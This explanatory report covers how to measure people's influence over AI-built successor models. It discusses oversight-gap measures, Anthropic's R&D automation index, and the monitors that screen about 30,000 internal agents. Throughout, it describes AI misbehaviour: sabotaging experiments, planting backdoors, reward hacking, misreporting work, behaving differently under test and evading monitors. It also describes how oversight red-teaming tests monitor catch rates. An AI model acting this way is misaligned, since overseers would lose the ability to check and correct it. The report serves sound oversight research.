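# Signs that people are losing the ability to shape the next generation of AI

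## What it means for people to shape the next generation of AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make these models and use their existing ones to help build the next. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. But people now hand over more of the work. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to its *When AI builds itself* (2026).

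A successor is a model built partly by an earlier model. Human influence over a successor is people's ability to direct, understand, check and stop its development, so that their choices change what it is like. Chan, Winter and colleagues (September 2026) warned in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automated research could weaken this influence and leave little time to restore it. The paper's authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; Dawn Song of Berkeley and Meta; and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field. They signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news site Infocom, but several help lead the companies whose research the warning concerns.

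### How a company makes a frontier model

In pretraining, the first stage, the company gathers a very large body of text and other data and has a neural network predict it piece by piece, adjusting the network slightly each time to improve its predictions. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes the result as "grown more than designed". Staff choose the data, the algorithm and the amount of computing power (compute), but nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line. Pachocki admits that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise OpenAI's researchers.

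The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be a program that checks the answer. For conduct, the grader is usually another AI model that judges whether an action fits a written statement of how the model being trained should behave. Models also learn to work through a problem in text before they answer, and people can read that reasoning.

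During and after training, staff test what the model can do and whether it misbehaves, for instance by cheating on tasks or hiding what it has done. Someone then has to decide whether to release it, first inside the company and later to the public. A large training run can take three months or more, and many smaller experiments feed into it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how researchers design a possible improvement, write a test for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, and merge what works into the main run.

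Earlier models now take part in almost all of this work. They write and review code, generate training data, grade the successor's attempts, watch training runs for faults and help analyse results. Grading affects the successor's character most directly, because the grades determine which behaviour training strengthens. Models have a much smaller part in deciding what to work on. OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) by phase of research, and high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of it in August 2026. Share of output is a weak measure of influence, though, because one paragraph of advice can redirect a month of experiments.

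### Directing, understanding, checking and stopping

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as both understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Control covers several acts, so it helps to divide it further and speak of four activities.

Directing means choosing the problems, the goals of training and the use of compute. An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how much of the other work AI can do while people keep that role. People chose the problem, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rules. A group of Claude agents designed every experiment. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about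 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in compute, although the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Understanding means knowing what the successor is like and how the pipeline produced it, well enough to predict what a change would do. This understanding was incomplete before any automation, for the reasons Pachocki gives, and delegation can reduce it further. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

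Checking means comparing the work and the resulting model with what people wanted. It includes code review, repeated experiments and tests for hidden faults. Stopping or correcting means halting a run, withdrawing a model or retraining it differently. For example, OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer of 2026.

People may have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a board may keep full authority to halt a training run even though nobody on the staff can tell when a halt is warranted, and a researcher may understand a flaw but have no power to delay the launch.

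### Whose influence

A company's staff hold all four kinds of influence directly, although not equally. Governments and the public exert influence indirectly, through reporting rules, outside audits and conditions on further development, and they can act only on what they learn. Chan, Winter and colleagues find that current reporting laws either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) opens by acknowledging that the world cannot currently see what happens inside AI companies.

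Letting outsiders examine a company solves part of this problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic to study how much AI is speeding up research there. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but a legislator who reads them has to trust METR's judgment on material that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

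Influence inside a company and influence outside it can move in opposite directions. Better monitoring tools give staff more influence but do nothing for a public that never sees the tools' output. Automation may also shift power among insiders. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that if companies need far fewer researchers, decisions about dangerous capabilities could fall to a handful of people with few checks on them. Politics also limits people's influence. In September 2026, OpenAI called for compatible international approaches to preserving human control and to deciding when development should slow or stop. The same month, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would reject any globalist scheme for controlling AI, Infocom reported.

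### The argument that the window may close

Chan, Winter and colleagues start from a feedback loop in which better models add to a company's research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better models. If this loop compresses years of progress into months or less, they call it an intelligence explosion.

They estimate the size of the workforce from the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that models can process. OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. They count those 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, which gives a workforce of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, assuming that expert-level models cost about as much to run as today's.

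Whether so many researchers would speed progress up depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour. The authors assume that

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ expresses how much additional labour helps and β how fast discoveries become harder. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. Historical data from three fields of AI research give averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time a year of progress at today's pace would take some five weeks.

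That number is uncertain because in two of the three fields the 90% interval for r extends below 1, where progress would fade instead. The data also come from years when compute was growing fast, which probably makes the estimate of r too high, and the equation leaves out limits on compute and data.

The speed of AI development affects how much influence people have over it, because they need time to decide. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build, so the authors want governments to prepare them in advance. "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close," they write. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse had already discussed windows of opportunity that close early.

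Part of the argument would hold even if progress never sped up. People who no longer do the research lose chances to notice problems and, in time, the expertise to fix them. A misaligned model (one whose aims differ from those its makers intended) could also "poison" the development of its successors. Anthropic likewise says that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and less understood. People would find it hard to regain their influence. A company's staff would have to relearn their own systems from code and results that models had produced, probably with help from models they had reason to doubt. If the company slowed down alone to do this, it would lose its lead to a competitor.

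### Replies

Many sceptics, including Naam in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), think the loop will run into bottlenecks. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists Naam's reasons: AI automates only short stretches of research, returns diminish, further acceleration would take exponentially more compute and money, and progress shows no sign of speeding up. METR's assessment contradicts the last of these for Anthropic. It found that progress there accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The compute objection is stronger. Chan, Winter and colleagues accept that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but they do not know whether experiments need this.

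Human influence depends a good deal on what the bottleneck in AI development is. A shortage of chips gives people time, however they use it. But Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and a company can remove that one by reviewing less. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls the human bottleneck "a good thing" and essential for remaining in control, but competition pushes companies to remove it.

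AI may also improve oversight. Agents leave logs and written reasoning that people can inspect, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. When Anthropic looked back at bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai, it found that automatic code review by Claude would have stopped roughly one in three of them. In August 2026 Anthropic described agents doing safety research on faults that public benchmarks can measure. It chose this task because an automated researcher's errors can slip past flawed human judgment when success is hard to judge. These tools are therefore most dependable when results are easy to measure, which is also when people need the least help. Pachocki adds that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, partly because models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

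The most hopeful reply is that developers can correct a model's faults in its successor by changing the data, the graders and the written principles. There is some evidence for this. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the Astra models are also part of the trend toward weaker monitoring. A new generation helps only if people notice the faults in time and do not depend on the faulty model to fix them.

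### Why a high share of automated work proves little

Programmers once wrote instructions for the processor by hand. Compilers, which translate readable code into these instructions, took over practically all of that work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues use this as an analogy for automation that increases human control, since developers can now write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. The analogy is limited because compiler bugs are rare, whereas AI models sometimes disobey instructions or misrepresent their work.

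Narayanan distinguishes delegating a task from automating it, and automating tasks from automating a whole process, which readers of automation figures tend to conflate. None of these guarantees faster progress, let alone a model that builds its successor without human help. Many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and ship only moderately faster. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify, and thinks they can stay in control as long as that work leaves enough points for oversight. He thinks this would break down in a fully closed loop, which has no such points.

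Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research doesn't show whether people have lost any of their ability to shape the next generation of AI. A low share wouldn't settle the question either, because a model that did only 2% of the work could have a great deal of influence if that work included choosing what to reward.

### What makes a good indicator

An indicator is a quantity that people can measure repeatedly as evidence of something harder to observe. A useful indicator of human influence must change when that influence changes, not only when work speeds up. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The figure also doesn't measure how much of the code the engineers read.

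Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often. That may mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes, or that people have stopped looking for them. To tell which, someone has to know how many mistakes there were to find. Planting some mistakes is one way to get that baseline.

Some signs also appear earlier than others. A count of incidents in which agents sabotaged real experiments is a lagging indicator, since it changes only after the damage is done. Tests of what models can do are leading indicators, but they stop being useful once models score near the top. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, models went from low single digits to near-perfect scores in two years, after which the test could no longer measure progress. How early a sign needs to appear depends on the response, since a company can halt a training run in a day but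 a new law may take years.

Finally, an indicator should be hard to game. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that companies may leave out weak results or report them selectively. Frontier models also increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour to them. Few measures meet all these criteria. OpenAI observes that the amount of code is easy to collect but hard to interpret, while more direct measures of research progress are difficult to build and validate. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore advise reading measures in combination. For example, if companies used AI for more of their high-stakes decisions while defects in its work were rising, that would be more worrying than either trend alone.

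## Fourteen proposed measures of automated AI research and its oversight

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan and colleagues, March 2026) proposes fourteen measures for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Some cover how much of AI research is automated and how fast AI advances. Ten relate in some way to oversight, and these are based on a distinction between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

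### The oversight gap

Oversight demand is the amount of oversight needed, and oversight achieved is the amount that takes place. The oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved. Oversight capacity is the expertise to follow the research, plus the working hours and monitoring tools to control it. Capacity can go unused because oversight takes time and money or because managers neglect it.

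Automation can narrow the gap. Agents that write routine code give their users more time to review, and automated reviewers may work better or more cheaply than people. Automation also reduces the demand for oversight if the models make fewer errors than the researchers they replace. But researchers may spend the time they save on making models more capable, which would speed up progress and raise that demand again.

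Automation can also widen the gap between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per week than people do, and all of it may need review. Their work may contain more errors, whether from lack of ability, poisoned training data or reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly). Some results may rest on mathematics that reviewers cannot follow. A company that employs fewer researchers also has fewer people to review the work. If each new model is a larger jump than the last, the decision to train one deserves more scrutiny than it does today.

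An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose a lab's staff have 500 hours a week to review changes to its training code. The lab makes 1,000 changes a week and each needs 30 minutes of review, so demand is 500 hours and the gap is zero. Agents then triple the number of changes, which raises demand to 1,500 hours. The staff still have only 500 hours, so nobody reviews 2,000 of the 3,000 changes.

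The lab responds with AI triage. A model reads every change and picks out the 600 riskiest, which still get 30 minutes of review each. The other 2,400 get seven and a half minutes each. The average review time falls to 12 minutes, and the total demand for review time falls to 600 hours.

| Stage (invented figures) | Changes per week | Minutes needed per change | Hours needed | Hours worked | Gap in hours |
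|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 1,000 | 30 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Agents triple the changes | 3,000 | 30 | 1,500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| AI triage | 3,000 | 12 | 600 | 500 | 100 |

With review hours fixed, the gap closes completely only if the time per change falls by the same factor as the number of changes rises, here to 10 minutes. Chan and colleagues would count the triage tool as additional capacity, but this example counts only human hours, so the tool lowers demand instead.

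The last row also assumes that the triage is right. If a tenth of the 2,400 supposedly safe changes needed the full 30 minutes, demand would really be 690 hours and the gap 190, almost twice what the lab calculates. Staff could test this by fully reviewing a random sample of those changes. A sample of 120 would take 45 additional hours and should contain about 12 that the model sorted wrongly. Real triage can be much steeper than this. At Anthropic, one monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to people, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

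The 30-minute figure is also a judgment. Someone who thought each change needed 45 minutes would conclude that a 250-hour gap already existed before the agents arrived. Because people disagree about how much research speed to give up for safety, Chan and colleagues track changes in demand and do not try to settle its absolute level.

### The four groups

The fourteen measures fall into four groups by how a company would collect them. The table gives the authors' ratings of each measure's feasibility and its sensitivity, which is how much commercially or personally delicate information it would reveal.

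| Group | Measure | Part of oversight it bears on | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI performance on research tasks | None | High | Low |
| Experimental | Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Demand | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Oversight red-teaming (staged sabotage) | Capacity | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Misalignment evaluations | Demand | High | Low to moderate |
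| Experimental | Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | None | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity | Capacity | High | Low |
| Survey | AI use in high-stakes decisions | Achieved, demand | Low to moderate | High |
| Operational | Researchers' time | Achieved | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operational | Retrospectives on defects | Achieved, demand | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
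| Operational | AI subversion incidents | Demand | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | Researcher headcount and performance | Capacity, achieved | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | Distribution of compute | None | Moderate to high | High |
| Organisational | Compute's share of research spending | None | High | Moderate |
| Organisational | AI permission lists | Demand | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

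Only four of the fourteen measures concern how much oversight people achieve, and all four are surveys or internal records that an outsider would struggle to reproduce. The measures that companies already publish most readily, such as benchmark scores, are the least informative about human influence.

Two of the experiments come closer to it. The trials with mixed teams compare people and AI working together with AI alone. If the people mainly oversee the AI and the mixed team does better, human oversight still improves the work. The same result would not be evidence about oversight if people and AI split the tasks and worked side by side. In oversight red-teaming, staff instruct a model to sabotage research inside a copy of the company's systems and count how often the real monitors catch it. This tests the monitors but cannot show whether a model would attempt sabotage without instructions.

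Surveys of productivity are easy to run but unreliable. Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. Researchers may also leave out gains on tasks they no longer regard as part of their job. Headcount can understate automation, because human work may become more valuable shortly before full automation, so a company could keep hiring while AI takes over more of the research. Compute's share of spending rises when agents replace staff, but also when chips become more expensive.

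### The measures closest to human influence

The survey on high-stakes decisions concerns who directs the research. After a major decision, such as launching a training run, dividing compute among teams or deploying a model, the researchers involved would record what AI contributed. Answers would range from analysis that informed the decision to recommendations that people adopted without significant changes. Researchers would also rate how crucial AI's contribution was and describe how they oversaw it.

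A company could add these questions to the sign-off forms it already uses, so the survey would take little extra work. Agreeing on which decisions count as high-stakes is harder. Researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and the answers don't show whether the decisions were good. Even an honest answer can be ambiguous, since people who adopt a recommendation unchanged may have examined it closely and agreed, or may have stopped examining recommendations at all.

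How researchers spend their time is a more direct measure of how much they check agents' work. Under a proposal that Chan and colleagues nickname "AI-powered Toggl", after a commercial time tracker, an AI classifier would sort what appears on researchers' screens into activities such as writing code, prompting agents and reviewing agents' output. The company would report the average share of time spent on each. The software would take moderate effort to build, and employees may object to the surveillance. A falling share for review would suggest that people are checking less, but the software cannot distinguish careful reading from a window left open, and it misses any thinking done away from the screen. The shares can also change because the company's priorities have changed. OpenAI already publishes a coarser figure, documented workweeks by research area, which rose 77% for safety and alignment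 between January and September 2026, but time spent on safety research is not the same as time spent checking what agents do.

Retrospectives come closest to measuring the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight done. A company takes a random sample of what AI has produced, such as code changes, analyses of experiments or logs from monitoring a training run. For each item, staff record whether and how closely a person reviewed it, whether AI helped with the review, and what defects were found and when. The company then reports, by severity, the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to find. If defects become more common even though people review as thoroughly as before, the need for oversight has risen.

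This oversight measure takes more work than any of the others. Engineers can usually agree that code is broken, but scientists may disagree about what counts as a flaw in an analysis, and flaws may emerge only long afterwards. Much of the output mixes human and AI work, so the company has to label which is which. Its existing tests may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones. Recent work will also tend to look better than it is because its defects have had less time to surface.

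Anthropic's analysis of past incidents on claude.ai started from bugs that had already caused problems, so it does not measure the defect rate of AI-written code as a whole.

A subversion incident is an attempt by a model, successful or not, to undermine real research, such as by sabotaging an experiment or planting a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in the code. The company would record the task, the model and its degree of autonomy, how staff detected the attempt, and whether the model appeared to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. Monitoring for such attempts takes considerable engineering and compute.

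A low incident count may mean that models behave well or that they evade the monitors. A high count can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, but many came from the company's own deliberate tests, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents from the preceding six months. It did so voluntarily, as there was no industry-wide standard for such disclosures, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. Until there is one, the count will depend heavily on what each company decides to call an incident.

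Permission lists set out which actions agents may take and how much human approval each requires. The actions might include modifying production code, starting a training run, deploying a model or opening sensitive data. Companies that use agents have to make these decisions anyway, so most of the work is collecting them from different teams and keeping the list current. The list can also change before an agent uses its new permissions, which makes it an earlier sign than a count of incidents.

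Its main weakness is that practice may differ from policy. Managers may grant exceptions easily, and people may click to approve actions without reviewing them. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, use full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%, according to a summary by CFA UK, a British society of investment professionals. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so looking only at their approval settings would overstate how much control they have given up. Wider permissions are also less worrying if agents have become much more reliable than people.

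### Who could collect the data

Nearly all of this information comes from inside the companies. Chan and colleagues advise the companies to start tracking oversight with high-stakes decisions, researchers' time and permission lists. They expect tracking subversion incidents to take somewhat more effort, and retrospectives to take the most. Governments could receive confidential reports on decisions, incidents, compute and spending, and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals.

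Outside groups can estimate headcount and the distribution of compute from public sources, and they can design surveys and time-tracking software for companies to use. Some also get access to internal data. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR obtained non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including how they use AI internally, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). This access matters because a company that fears government intervention has a reason to understate how much it has automated. Common definitions matter too, because nobody can compare two companies' defect rates if one counts a quick glance as human review and the other counts only a detailed audit.

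### The CSET list

Two months before Chan and colleagues published their list, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gave one with a different purpose. It came out of a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The participants disagreed about whether automated research would lead to an explosion of progress or a plateau, and they wanted evidence that could help decide between the two.

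This list also has fourteen entries. Three are broad capabilities: completing tasks that take people a long time, handling "messy" tasks with vague goals, and learning new facts and skills while working. Four are benchmarks for increasingly sophisticated research work, from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy and leadership. The other seven are signs from inside companies: spending, hiring, the size of the tasks that staff delegate to AI, new tasks for people, the gap between internal and public models, the pace of research progress, and researchers' own impressions. The list marks six of the fourteen as especially valuable, and three of those as also easy to collect now: the length of tasks AI can complete, the pace of research progress, and researchers' impressions.

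The two lists overlap on spending, staffing, staff views and the efficiency of training. But CSET's list barely covers oversight. It includes the frequency of human review only as one way to gauge how much work AI has taken on, and it has no entry for escaped defects, sabotage or permissions. The list by Chan and colleagues is therefore more useful for judging human influence. However, CSET's includes the gap between internal and public models, which theirs omits. That gap matters for governments and the public, who may be examining a released model while the company already uses a stronger one to build the next. CSET's entry on new tasks is also helpful, since it can show whether people's role in research is disappearing or moving elsewhere.

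Toner and colleagues doubt that more data will settle the dispute. People who expect a plateau can say that AI has automated only the tasks that are easy to specify and will soon stall, while those who expect an explosion can say that developers will soon remove whatever is holding AI back. Toner and colleagues also knew of no benchmarks for research ideas or strategy, and they warn that data on these may appear only shortly before full automation. Chan and colleagues describe a similar problem: if human direction is the last bottleneck, automating it could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measures. Measures of oversight depend less on this dispute, because a company can see that its reviewers are falling behind without forecasting AI progress.

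### What value is too high

None of the fourteen measures comes with a value at which a company should stop or slow down. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) raise this objection in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* and propose that development of a piece of work stop if the responsible staff cannot show that they understand it. They also point out that oversight red-teaming, as Chan and colleagues describe it, tests automated monitors more than the understanding of the people in charge.

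The objection is serious, particularly because many of the measures are lagging indicators. In a summary of their paper, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people still need to work out what to do as full automation approaches, which they leave to future research. But any single cut-off would be hard to defend while companies define defects and incidents differently. Bodkin and colleagues themselves quote an AI researcher who thought a red line loses its connection to the underlying risk as it becomes more concrete.

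Reading the measures together, as Chan and colleagues advise, can make up for some of their weaknesses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company records 20 subversion attempts in three months. The true number would be about 25 if its monitors catch 80% of staged sabotage, but about 100 if they catch only 20%. The estimate is rough, because a model told to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that misbehaves unprompted. Review time is also easier to interpret alongside defect data. A drop in review hours may be harmless if serious defects stay rare and people find them quickly, but it is a bad sign if defects are taking longer to find.

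## Anthropic's index of how much research its model leads

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published the first of what it says will be regular figures on automated research. They cover how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) Claude does, how the company monitors its agents, and how it divides its compute. Most headlines were about the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which put the share of the R&D that Claude "leads" at 26% in August. Anthropic defines "leads" using a scale borrowed from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI.

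### Epoch AI's task list and scale

Economists who study automation usually break jobs down into tasks using O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations. Its descriptions are too broad for tracking AI research. For example, the first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of tasks for AI companies alone.

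They drew up more than 60 tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category "Run", for example, includes watching training runs for faults, keeping computing clusters healthy and keeping released models available to users. If AI seemed likely to automate two parts of a task at very different times, they split the task. They took particular care over tasks that call for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training recipe. They then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far they thought current AI automates it, and they admit these ratings are quite subjective.

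The table applies the six levels to one invented job, finding out why a training run keeps crashing.

| Level | Division of work | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | People do everything | An engineer reads the logs and fixes the fault |
| AL1, marginal | AI helps with lookups or wording | The engineer asks a model what an error code means |
| AL2, assists | AI speeds up parts, and a person drives and reviews everything | A model summarises the logs, and the engineer works out the cause |
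| AL3, collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions | The engineer names three suspects, the model tests each, and the engineer chooses a fix |
| AL4, leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks for the cause, and the model finds it and proposes a fix for approval |
| AL5, autonomous | AI works with little or no human involvement | A model notices the crashes, finds the cause and installs a fix unprompted |

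The step from AL3 to AL4 matters most for human influence, because the model takes over most of the decisions within the task. Anthropic described such a case in June. A routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says the work would normally take two to three days.

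### How Anthropic rates its own work

Anthropic applied the scale to its internal records, including Slack messages and documentation. In July 2026 its researchers sampled 20% of activity each week, and a Claude agent classified 15,000 tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. In a random sample of that size, a simple share of 26% would be within one percentage point of the true value, so mistakes in the ratings matter far more than sampling error.

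Suppose Claude wrongly promoted one in ten AL3 tasks to AL4 and made no other errors. If 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, the true AL4 share x satisfies

x + 0.1 × (0.90 − x) = 0.26

which makes x about 19%. Such mistakes are easy to imagine. If a researcher steers an agent in conversation across a desk, the records may show only the agent's work. Replacing the rater with a newer Claude model could also move the index without any change in the research.

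Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The same problem affects a figure from June, because it relies on Claude to judge Claude's work. That figure put Claude's success rate in coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

In another June study, Anthropic did test its judge for bias. The judge had been comparing models' suggestions with researchers' chosen next steps in cases where the researcher had gone in the wrong direction. Anthropic then gave it 127 cases in which the researcher's choice was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A similar test of the index would have people rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic plans to embed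 outside evaluators and wants them to monitor these measurements, so they could run this test.

They would also be useful because Anthropic has reasons to want the number both higher and lower. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's position on AI legislation, included the 26% in a list of complaints. By then Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome a high figure.

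Any measure of the share of work Claude leads also depends on how tasks are weighted. In a week, a team might fix 80 bugs at half an hour each and run ten experiments at 12 hours each. If Claude led 60 of the bug fixes and none of the experiments, it would lead 67% of the tasks but only 19% of the hours. Neither weighting accounts for how much each task affects the next model.

The mix of tasks can also change. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. If Claude took over the old tasks while people moved to new ones, an index based only on the old tasks would overstate automation. Anthropic compared its July tasks with a set from January 2026 and found no increase in wholly new work for people, which is somewhat reassuring but covers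 only six months.

### The August results

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and Anthropic found none at AL5. The 90% includes the 26% that Claude led, so Claude collaborated without leading on at least 64% of the work. Some news reports did not separate the work Claude led from the work it collaborated on. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026), for instance, describes about 90% as work done "in collaboration" under close human direction, which fits only AL3.

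The change since February is too large for modest rating errors to explain. If the rater's standards stayed the same, then in half a year people at Anthropic handed the model most of the decisions in about a quarter of their tasks.

### Monitoring 30,000 agents

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company has more than 3,500 employees, according to Inc. Russia, so that is roughly eight agents per employee. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists three variables Anthropic uses to assess its monitoring: coverage (how much of the agents' activity the monitors see), latency (how soon they see it) and escalation rate (how much they pass on for further review).

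An online monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total and nearly 700 a day.

A separate offline system examines transcripts afterwards, partly to catch problems that develop slowly or across several agents. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every 1,000, so it must process between 50 million and 100 million a week. It passes about 50 cases a week to people. If each case is a single transcript, people see one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and one in every one to two million overall.

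The two systems probably do not cover exactly the same work. A billion decisions a month across that many transcripts would average only two to five per transcript, which seems too few for agents on long tasks. Keeping the two systems' rates separate is therefore safer.

A low blocking rate is as ambiguous as a low count of subversion incidents, because the monitor may miss most of what it should stop. Oversight red-teaming could show how much it misses. Some blocks are also not cases of misbehaviour. If the monitor wrongly stopped one in every 100,000 harmless decisions, it would produce 10,000 false alarms a month, nearly half of all blocks.

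Anthropic says individual agents rarely misbehave, but warns that a single decision could have larger consequences as automation increases. A steady blocking rate would therefore be less reassuring each year. The number of cases that reach people is a better indicator of human influence. If the offline system flagged twice as many transcripts and people still looked at 50 cases a week, they would see half the share of suspicious activity they saw before, even if the models' behavior hadn't changed.

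### Safety's share of compute

In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, such as alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). Safety work made up about 12% of the research that AI itself carried out. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, and Mint both report the figures this way. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote instead that 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources went to safety monitoring. But the 12% figure covers only the research that AI carried out, and safety work includes much more than monitoring.

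Read correctly, the two shares also reveal how much safety research depends on AI. Let f be the fraction of research compute that goes to AI-driven work. AI-driven safety work then uses 0.12f of all research compute, while safety work as a whole uses 0.06. AI's part of the safety compute is therefore

0.12f / 0.06 = 2f

or twice its part of research compute overall. It follows that f cannot be much above one half. If f were 25%, AI would drive half of the compute for safety research but only about 23% of the compute for everything else.

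The 12% is less reassuring than it looks because, by this measure, Anthropic has gone further in automating the research that should help people check a successor model than in automating its other research. That may still be a good use of Claude, particularly if safety teams would otherwise be understaffed.

Both shares come from a single week, so they cannot show a trend. Anthropic calls them conservative because it counted as capability work any compute that advanced safety and capability equally. Some safety research also depends more on experts than on chips. However, outsiders can check compute more easily than most inputs to research, and Anthropic thinks it could be important in a future agreement to slow development (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

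### Claude's share of the code

Before the index, people most often cited Claude's share of Anthropic's code, which was more than 80% in May 2026. The company's leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. The lower figure counts only production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, and it misses some of Claude's production code because the tracking has gaps.

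Output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. It rose faster in 2026, as models worked alone for longer, and reached eight times its 2024 level.

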